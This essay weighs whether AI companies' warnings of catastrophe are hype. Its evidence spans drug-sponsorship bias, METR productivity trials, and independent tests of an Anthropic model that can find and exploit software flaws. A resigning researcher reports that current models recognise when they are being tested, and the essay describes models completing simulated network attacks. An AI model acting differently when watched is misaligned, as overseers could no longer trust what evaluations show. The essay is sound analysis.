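There is a wide range between a message that carries no information and one that can be taken at face value. Medicine has the best measurements of where interested parties' messages tend to fall in that range, because companies and outsiders often test the same kinds of products.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), from Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for the first figure and low quality for the second. They couldn't tell whether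 results on harms differed, because they had only four papers and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

The sponsored studies were no sloppier than the others by the usual standards, and they did better at blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment). So a reader couldn't have spotted the bias with an ordinary checklist. Their conclusions agreed with their own results less often than in other studies, which was one clue to the bias and is a reason to read the results instead of the conclusions.

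Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent trials favour 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't, or 50% overall. Sponsored trials, at 1.27 times that rate, would favour 63.5% overall, perhaps 85% of the drugs that work and 42% of those that don't. A favourable independent trial would then raise the probability that a drug works from 0.5 to 0.80, and a favourable sponsored trial would raise it to 0.67. Under these made-up but plausible figures, the sponsored trial deserves less weight than the independent one but is still evidence that the drug works.

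Sponsored and independent studies may differ in other ways, for example because companies test more promising drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by using psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs under different sponsors. A draft of the study reports that a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial, and was 73% more likely to be the most effective drug in the trial.

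Even among the most cited clinical trials, the source of funding is linked to the result. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's treatment, against 80% of those with mixed funding.

Industry funding doesn't always bias results in the sponsor's favour. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, and found larger effects in the studies without industry funding. The industry-funded studies still drew favourable conclusions more often, in 18 of 19 cases against 21 of 28, although chance could explain that difference. Perhaps companies want accurate animal results before they pay for human trials, but also want good publicity. Someone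 who had assumed that industry funding inflates results would have been wrong about the effect sizes.

In all these cases, a company made its product look good in the ordinary way. The closest equivalent in AI is a company's report that its model is capable and safe, and readers should discount such reports. A company that calls its own product a threat to humanity is doing something different, so anyone who claims that doing so serves the company's interests has to show that separately.

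### The case that fear sells AI

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril, who writes for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, argues that AI companies draw attention to future dangers so that present harms look small and only the companies seem able to handle the technology.

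His evidence is mostly about politics. Official documents on AI risk from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 dealt with documented problems and did not mention the collapse of society. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, but none of them paused. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement on the risk of extinction. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating its words, and moments later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States.

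This shows that the companies' framing reached the people who write the rules. It is weaker evidence of a strategy, because ChatGPT came out between the 2021 documents and the 2023 speech and could have changed politicians' worries on its own. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that there was a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that the executives noticed the story worked and pushed it.

Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) makes a more specific complaint about the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4. A system card is a document in which a company describes a model's training, failures and safety problems. This one includes an alarming story about what GPT-4 did but leaves out the prompts and interventions of the people involved, and writers such as Yuval Noah Harari have since repeated the story to a large audience. The article points out that companies publish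 these cards voluntarily, and suggests that they make their products sound scary because it is "the best advertising money can’t buy". That motive is a guess, but anyone can check the omission by comparing the card with a full account of the experiment, and the omission is a good reason to distrust the story whatever OpenAI was thinking.

The computer scientist Cal Newport calls AI companies' warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a glossy report saying that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. If the companies believe their warnings, he argues, they should stop work immediately and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He thinks they are behaving monstrously in either case.

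The Ford comparison is funny because the report would ruin Ford, which raises the question of why the same behaviour should help Anthropic. The usual answer is Serazio's, that the power to end civilisation impresses investors, whereas a burning truck only shows that the product is defective. That may be right, but it needs its own evidence.

Newport's dilemma also leaves out people who believe the warnings but carry on because they expect a competitor to do so if they stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes this as a trap in which "Nobody believes they can unilaterally stop". That belief is convenient for a well-paid researcher and may be badly reasoned, but someone can hold it sincerely. The dilemma is also about how the companies ought to behave, so neither half of it bears on whether the danger exists.

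### Which companies warn

If warnings about extinction sell AI, companies that sell AI should tend to issue them. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said that AI could cause human extinction, and so has Musk, who founded xAI. But the heads of most of the largest technology companies played down the danger when interviewers asked about it. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that it was not something to worry about. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up".

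Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, doesn't fit the marketing theory well. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told The New Yorker in 2023 that AI was no different from the way microwaves work. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out, so investors evidently didn't need warnings of catastrophe to become interested in AI.

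A defender of the theory can narrow it to young companies, which have few customers and have to convince investors that they are building something enormous. Large, established companies, by contrast, have other products and a lot to lose from regulation. This narrower theory fits the record much better, but so does the rival account that worried people founded the companies that warn. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to make AI safe, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was moving recklessly. Both accounts predict warnings from these companies and few from Microsoft or Amazon, so the pattern refutes only the broad claim that fear helps every company sell AI.

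### When they warn

The narrower version also predicts that a company using warnings to raise money will issue more of them when it is raising more.

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, its future chief executive Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When he testified to Congress in May 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects, but according to Yudkowsky and Soares he didn't mention that threat. He did sign the statement on extinction the same month. In November he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and in September 2024 he published an essay that didn't mention extinction. Altman's warnings became milder over these years, while OpenAI's need for money grew enormously.

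That counts against the theory that warnings raise money. It does suggest that Altman's interests affect what he says, perhaps because he came to fear regulation more than he needed attention. If so, he now has an interest in reassuring people, and readers should discount his reassurances rather than his warnings.

Amodei published a very optimistic essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024, when Anthropic was also looking for money. The essay on dangers that The New Republic found suspicious came out shortly before a funding round. Someone could explain either essay as an attempt to attract investors. A company that is raising money half the time will publish about half its essays while raising money, whatever it writes about, so a single coincidence shows very little. A proper test would list all of Anthropic's public statements, have people who don't know the dates rate how alarming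 each one is, and compare the ratings with the dates of its funding talks.

### Who else warns

Katja Grace, who has spent much of her career researching the future of AI, was tired of hearing that chief executives had invented the risk. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, she recounts her own experience year by year. In 2008 she tried to contact Yudkowsky to ask why she should worry about AI. In 2009 she stayed for a few months with people who did worry about it, and counted about twenty of them in the area south of San Francisco. Both were before DeepMind began in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In 2016 she led a survey of experts on progress in AI, in which the median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was already 5%.

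The claim that AI companies invented the idea is therefore false. Many people who don't work for the companies now repeat the warning too, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea that the warning is a corporate PR stunt was "demonstrably false" (testimony on openparliament.ca). He added that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate the danger to promote a product.

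Outsiders have interests too. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and Vinsel originally aimed his complaint about criti-hype at academics with grants to study risks. But these people don't gain when Anthropic's valuation rises, so anyone who wants to dismiss them has to give them a different motive. Someone who supplies a new motive for each new speaker is close to having a catch-all explanation.

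The best reply came from a reader who commented on Grace's post. This reader answered "Obviously not" to whether the idea was invented to promote AI, but "I can't immediately say no!" to whether it is being used for that. Another commenter added that the idea could be true and still be useful for chief executives to talk about, because it implies, without sounding like a sales pitch, that AI will be important enough to justify the investment. This commenter argued that if talk of danger were simply bad for business, we would expect fewer chief executives to talk about it.

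Grace's history doesn't contradict any of this. It shows where the idea came from, but treating that as proof of how companies use the idea today would be the genetic fallacy, in the companies' favour. A narrower version of the marketing theory is still believable, in which some companies emphasise a danger that others had already identified, partly because it suits them. This is probably true of some companies some of the time, but it gives no reason to think that the danger is unreal.

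### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon is a hard case for the cynical view, because he gave up shares in Anthropic when he resigned. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, and announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that he had been there for four months, and that employees must stay for six before they receive any of their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told her.

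If he had only wanted attention, he could have waited until November, taken the shares and posted the same words. Mills contrasts him with other researchers who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably already had their shares. He may also have given up a lot of money, since the company was hoping to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $2 trillion, according to The Business Index's *Why an Anthropic Researcher's Exit Could Rattle AI's $2 Trillion Bet* (2026).

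Coxon had previously worked at OpenAI and still owned shares in it, so he could still profit if fear makes the whole industry look more valuable. But he accused OpenAI of behaving irresponsibly as well, and said he was leaving the industry. He also gained a great deal of attention, with 169 million views within five days according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Some people would pay a lot for that, though nobody could have counted on it beforehand.

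The public heard about Coxon because he resigned, which also affects how much his resignation shows. The earlier calculation, which went from 0.3 to 0.72, assumed the listener had picked one employee in advance. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 researchers, and each has a 0.003 probability of resigning in this way if the danger is real and 0.0005 if it isn't. The ratio for each person is still 6. But the chance that at least one of them resigns is 0.95 if the danger is real and 0.39 if it isn't, so hearing of such a resignation moves the listener only from 0.3 to 0.51. In a large enough industry, somebody will resign in alarm whether or not the danger is real. It is more informative to know how many resign and how many of their colleagues agree with them.

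Some colleagues did agree. Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, wrote that the company doesn't have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and is "not clearly on track to". An employee has little reason to invent this for a sales campaign, since it describes an unsolved problem in the employer's own work. Amodei's response is harder to interpret. paddo quotes him as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published a plan to keep building. He had little to lose by agreeing, and might well have done so whether he was sincere or just wanted to make the story less damaging.

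Coxon's sacrifice in resigning and Hubinger's reply are direct evidence that people who build AI believe their own warnings, which makes it hard to maintain that the researchers are all pretending. The resignation is weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone, because that depends on how good Coxon's judgment is.

He was also fairly careful about what he had seen. Stanciuc points out that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure they are under, but didn't call it fake. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but worried about what the race would lead it to do. Someone inventing a story to damage or advertise the company would probably have included something more dramatic.

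He told her that current models know when researchers are testing them and think about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Researchers with access to the models can check that without knowing anything about Coxon's shares.

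## Which charges of hype can be tested

Anyone can check a charge of hype by comparing what someone claimed with what researchers found. The gap may be large, small or zero, and measuring it doesn't require knowing the speaker's motives.

Measuring hype requires a precise claim. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines AI hype as claims about a system that have neither empirical nor rigorous theoretical support. For example, if a model gets a high score on a multiple-choice test, its developer should report the score and not say that the model understands language. In one clear case that Thais recalls, the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, to advertise a better result.

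### What press offices add

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, measured exaggeration on a larger scale. They compared 462 health press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They checked whether a press release contained stronger advice than the paper, presented a correlation as a cause, or applied findings from animals to people. They ranked causal statements on a seven-point scale, on which "linked to" is weaker than "might increase", which is weaker than "increases".

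Among the press releases that could be checked for each kind of exaggeration, 40% exaggerated the advice, 33% the causal claim and 36% the relevance to people. When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories about it did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. At these rates, roughly seven in ten of the exaggerated stories among the 261 in this part of the study followed an exaggerated press release. Much of the blame therefore seems to belong to universities rather than journalists, though this isn't proof, because a striking result may tempt a press officer and a journalist to exaggerate independently.

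The study found little sign that exaggeration attracts coverage, although people usually assume press officers exaggerate for that reason. Among press releases about correlations, 57% of those with an exaggerated claim got some coverage, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. Dutch researchers found that newspapers were 1.5 times as likely to pick up exaggerated press releases, so it is unclear whether exaggeration works. This matters for arguments about AI, where critics often treat the rewards of hype as obvious.

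*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The result for causal claims was almost the same, with exaggeration in 82% of stories after an exaggerated press release and 16% after an accurate one. The result for advice did not hold up, and news stories were, if anything, slightly less likely to exaggerate advice when the press release had done so. The researchers suspect that this was because of how they defined exaggerated advice. If a study links chocolate to better health and the press officer adds a reminder not to eat too much, the reminder counts as exaggerated advice because it wasn't in the paper.

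Exaggeration about animal studies had also fallen, from 36% of the relevant press releases to 21%. British universities had agreed in the meantime to be more open about their animal research, which may explain the change. Bratton, Adams and colleagues later reported that overstated causal claims had become rarer too (*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, 2020). Nobody could have detected either improvement using a catch-all charge of hype.

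### Developers who felt faster

The best-known measurement of exaggerated beliefs about AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then assigned each task at random to one condition or the other, and measured

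S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed) − 1

A negative S means AI saves time. If a task takes 60 minutes without AI and 71 minutes with it, S is about +18%.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were even further off. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning researchers 38%.

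None of the programmers was selling anything, and they had just done the work themselves. So people can honestly overestimate a technology, and a user who sincerely reports that AI has doubled their output may still be wrong. The result also shows how large such an error can be without the person noticing it.

However, the trial was small and its setting was unusual. The programmers knew their projects very well, the projects had strict standards, and the tools dated from early 2025. The researchers examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warned that the result did not show that AI is useless in other work, and that it could not be used to predict how later models would perform. METR (2025) also worried that people would overgeneralize the result, particularly since METR's own tests showed AI systems completing tasks that take people an hour or two.

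METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). This time, the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so either reduction could be due to chance.

METR did not trust these numbers, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one completed none of the tasks for which the coin had ruled out AI. The trial therefore missed the tasks and people for which AI probably helped most, and METR thinks it likely that the true saving was larger than the measured one. (The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which can't have helped.)

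Surveys avoid this problem but bring back the one that the first trial exposed. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value and speed of their work. The median answer was 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording, and 3 times for speed. Value and speed can differ because AI makes some unimportant tasks very quick. A researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, with little benefit to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least ten times on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

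Estimates from records of people's work vary widely. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate, from 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data on 22,000 developers whose individual gains persisted. But the time spent reviewing code, the bugs per developer and the incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains.

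The most recent results suggest large effects. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold speed-up is relative to an older AI model, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

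As of late 2026, anyone who cites the 19% slowdown as a fact about current AI is going beyond the evidence. The trial tested tools that are now well over a year old, and METR itself believes the slowdown has since become a speedup. Citing the figure this way is also hype by the usual definition, although it benefits sceptics.

### Does hype follow a cycle?

People who think AI is overhyped often add that it has reached the "peak of inflated expectations". The phrase comes from the hype cycle, a chart that Gartner, a technology advisory firm, introduced in 1995 and updates every year. In the chart, expectations rise to a peak after a breakthrough, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb more slowly to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for.

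The axes of Gartner's hype cycle chart have no units, so a fall in expectations could last six months or fifteen years and still fit the curve. If a technology never recovers, a defender of the chart can say it is still in the trough. Gartner also estimates how many years each technology will take to reach the plateau, and those estimates are much easier to check.

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed the annual hype cycle charts. Of the more than 200 technologies that had appeared on them, only a handful had moved through the cycle roughly as the curve implies, and more than 50 had appeared in only one year. In *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), van Lente, Spitters and Peine compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and found that the peaks and disappointments differed considerably in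 size and shape.

The Economist estimated in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to disappointment to wide use. Many others spread without a period of disappointment, and about six in ten of those that go through one never recover.

These counts depend on what the investigators treated as a technology and as a recovery, but they still make the hype cycle a poor basis for forecasting AI. Most technologies haven't followed its pattern of a crash and then a recovery, and the chart doesn't support a forecast of a crash with no recovery.

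### What would count against each charge

The claim that warnings serve AI companies raises the questions about motive already discussed. For each of the other four meanings of "it's all hype", the table gives a result that should make a critic less confident.

| Claim | An observation that would count against it | The evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The technology does less than stated | Outsiders reproduce the stated results on new tasks | Wrong about much mathematics and programming, but right about some claims that AI can replace employees |
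| Its makers exaggerate | Outside measurements match the companies' own statements | Mixed, with some overstatement and some apparent understatement |
| Its market value is too high | Profits grow enough to reward investors who bought at today's prices | Undecided, because the price depends on future profits |
| Attention to it hides present harms | People who hear about extinction remain as concerned about present harms | Experiments on the public count against it, while its effect on lawmakers is unclear |

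*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures capability by the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, this was about an hour in March 2025. It is now 27 hours for the best public models, and it doubles about every 3.6 months. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. These findings are compatible because most jobs require people to complete long tasks more than half the time, and because METR's tasks have checkable answers, which much office work doesn't.

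Exaggeration is harder to judge because outsiders often depend on the company for their evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week METR study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can check METR's independence more easily than its reasoning.

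METR also reviewed Anthropic's public report on this kind of risk. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic's report was too reassuring. That should surprise a critic who expects AI companies to exaggerate the power of their products at every opportunity.

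The charge that AI companies are overvalued becomes testable once someone calculates the profit that a valuation requires. In September 2026, Anthropic was hoping for a valuation of $2 trillion. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year, receive no dividends, and in ten years will pay 25 times the company's annual profit for its shares. The company must then be worth 2 × 1.1^10, or about $5.2 trillion, which requires an annual profit of about $207 billion. Critics and enthusiasts can disagree about whether it will earn that much, but no test of what a model can do will settle the matter this year.

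Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about distraction directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about AI as a threat to humanity became more concerned about catastrophe, but not noticeably less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. These results support Merchant's more relaxed view more than Marcus's worry about talk of the end of the world, at least for ordinary readers. The experiments could not show whether a legislature with limited time neglects one problem while it debates another, which is closer to what Kayser-Bril suspects happened in Europe.

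### The announcement of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 one announcement provoked nearly every form of the hype charge. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It did not plan to release the model to the public.

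Anthropic was calling its own product, Mythos, too dangerous to sell, so it was natural to suspect marketing. But the announcement could have been both marketing and accurate. The charge of marketing is testable only if it means that Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos could do, which led to different expectations than if Anthropic had described Mythos accurately.

| | If Anthropic inflated its claims | If its claims were accurate |
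|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | Mythos does about as well as earlier models | Mythos clearly does better |
| False alarms | Programmers reject many of the reported flaws | Programmers confirm most of them |
| Fixed flaws | Few important repairs follow | Many important repairs follow |
| Rivals' models | Existing models can already do the same | Rivals are behind at first but soon catch up |

The last prediction in the right-hand column is Anthropic's own, since it wrote that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread.

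The independent test came within about a week, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with early access to the model. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that judging Anthropic's motives was not part of AISI's job, and that AISI had run the same kinds of test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos fairly with earlier models.

AISI published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos completed 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. AISI also ran "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed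 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI called this a step up in a field that was already improving quickly.

This is what we would expect if Anthropic's claims were accurate, and it is hard to reconcile with their being inflated. On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison published *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). A week later, he wrote that AISI's analysis backed up Anthropic's claims (Willison, 2026).

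The test had limits that favour the critics. AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to vulnerable networks, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A company with a good security team would be a harder target. The 20-hour estimate describes the length of the task, so it does not show that Mythos would beat skilled professionals at it. With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

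AISI soon tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reported in May, in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, that it finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second simulation in three of ten. The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence by itself, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much, in that direction, nearly one time in five. Finishing the second simulation is better evidence of progress, because no earlier model had done it.

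Anthropic's evidence about false alarms was mostly examples of flaws the model had found. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, calls such stories "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes". The flaws were real, and the programmers responsible for the software had repaired them before the announcement. But a list of successes doesn't show how many reports were wrong. AISI's tests don't show this either, because they record only whether a model retrieves the hidden text, not how often it wrongly suspects a flaw along the way.

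For many of the flaws that programmers had not yet repaired, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its report, a short code computed from the text. Changing the text would change the code, so when Anthropic releases the report, anyone can confirm that it was written by April. This is a good way to make a claim checkable without helping attackers, but other people still have to judge whether the flaw is serious.

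The record on repairs is the critics' best evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes the security firm VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of software flaws its AI had found. By November, the list had 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. That is about 4% fixed, seven months after Anthropic promised to use these abilities to help defenders.

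It isn't clear how much this counts against the claim about Mythos itself. Many of the unrepaired flaws may be false alarms or trivial, or they may be real and waiting for a few unpaid volunteers to deal with them. A tool that finds flaws faster than anyone can repair them would produce a list like this. Independent experts could check a random sample of the 4,866 to find out how many are real and how many are serious. Until someone does that, Anthropic's claim that its model could find and exploit flaws has much better support than its suggestion that the project would make software safer.

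Results from rivals' models also partly supported both sides. No earlier model had matched Mythos in AISI's tests, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came close. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Anthropic was right that such abilities would spread quickly. Critics who doubted that Mythos was uniquely capable were also right, if they meant that its lead would be short.

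A sceptic could accept all this and still think the excitement excessive. Airbus Protect (2026), a security company, used AISI's results to argue that security teams should focus on the costs of using such a model rather than the marketing, and expected a more expensive phase of "the same old arms race". Willison passed on a similar point from Drew Breunig, who noticed that the model did better the more AISI spent on running it. If that continues, defenders will have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers do. Both criticisms concern the technology's likely effects, and they apply only if the technology works.

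The decision to restrict release is much weaker evidence than the tests. A worried company would restrict a dangerous model, and a company that wanted to make a model sound dangerous might do the same. Anthropic gave up ordinary sales for a time and promised up to $100 million in free use, but free use costs the provider less than its list price and can attract paying customers. It also announced what participants would pay afterwards. By October 2026 it was offering a later Mythos model to security professionals who passed its checks. This fits its stated plan to widen access as safeguards improved, but it would also fit a plan to build demand. Someone judging the April announcement from the restriction alone should have kept roughly the view they held before.

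### Criticism that does not aim to predict

Some critics think checking the companies' claims misses the point. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something it can't, or will soon be able to do something it won't. They agree there is plenty of it. But they object that calling something hype is a technical complaint, while the harms that worry them are political and would remain even if nobody exaggerated.

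One of Blix and Glimmer's examples is the United States government's use of AI to search foreign students' social media posts and cancel visas. They argue that the system's mistakes, which an engineer would count as failures, serve the government's purpose, because people who can't tell who will be next keep quiet. On this view, a critic who complains about the error rate has misunderstood what the system is for.

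Blix and Glimmer make a similar argument about wages. An employer can tell workers that AI will replace them whether or not it could do the job as well, and the threat may be enough to hold down pay. Even a mediocre system may take over work if it is cheap enough, as cheap furniture has displaced better furniture. They think workers should hear a threat in the promises that companies use as advertising to investors.

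Chowdhary, Zhang and Green, who describe hype as a means of entrenching the industry, draw a practical conclusion from a similar view. The usual remedy for hype is to teach people more about what AI can and can't do, but they recommend contesting the industry's power by undermining the legitimacy of those who promote AI and organising people to pursue other uses of technology.

Both arguments centre on judgments about what is good or just. Neither "a few companies should not decide how a society uses AI" nor "it is wrong to frighten students into silence" rules out any observation. Popper designed his test for claims about how the world is, so failing it doesn't count against these judgments, and a critic who holds one doesn't have to name a benchmark score that would make them give it up. People can still argue about such judgments rationally by asking whether someone applies a principle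 consistently, pointing to a case in which it has unacceptable results, or showing that it conflicts with something the person values more.

This freedom also means that the judgment can't support a conclusion about what AI can do. Being certain that it would be unjust for AI to replace translators gives a person no reason to expect the next model to translate badly. Likewise, an excellent translation doesn't make replacing the translators just.

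Most political criticism combines such judgments with factual claims, and the factual claims still need evidence. Blix and Glimmer expect AI to lower wages in the middle of the market for skilled work. Economists can test that by comparing pay in occupations where employers adopt AI early with pay in similar occupations where they don't. The claim that hype concentrates power in the industry is also causal. Evidence that companies gained just as much money and influence where the public heard few extravagant promises would count against it.

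Blix and Glimmer also claim that language models are inherently unsuited to telling truth from "bullshit", by which they mean text produced without regard for truth. Their political argument doesn't support this claim, and the mathematics of October 2026 is hard to reconcile with it. A defender could reasonably reply that it was the proof-checking software that separated valid proofs from invalid ones. But that is an argument about how the system works, of the kind Marcus and others are having, and concern about visas or wages doesn't help to decide it.

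Existing facial recognition systems misidentify Black people more often than white people, which has contributed to false arrests. But Blix and Glimmer say that even a system that never made a mistake would be harmful, because it would help the police enforce policies that the two regard as racist. Their political objection doesn't depend on the technical one, so someone who agrees with them can accept every accuracy figure the manufacturer publishes and still oppose the system.

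## How forecasters test a critical stance

A critic of AI can test the factual part of their objections by forecasting. The critic writes questions about the future, gives each a probability, waits for the answers and scores the forecasts. Researchers have used this method on experts in politics and economics since the 1980s. It works equally well on AI enthusiasts, who can answer the same questions.

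### From a stance to a question

A critic might think that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's plan to make software safer with its Mythos model, is mostly publicity. Nobody can settle that claim, but the critic presumably also expects few repairs to come of the project. In November 2026, Anthropic's public list had 217 flaws marked as fixed. So the critic could ask, "Will the list show at least 1,000 fixed flaws on 31 December 2027?" The critic might give this a probability of 0.2, and someone who admires the project might give it 0.7.

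The question has a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the next year in this form. A good question also needs a rule for awkward cases. For example, Anthropic might stop publishing the list, or start counting a flaw as fixed when someone merely closes the report on it. The two sides should agree beforehand what happens in such cases and who decides.

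METR's second trial of programmers shows how easily a forecasting question can fail to settle a dispute. Suppose someone had asked whether METR would find that AI saves programmers at least 10% of their time. The measured saving was above 10% for returning programmers and below 10% for new ones, so both sides could have claimed to be right.

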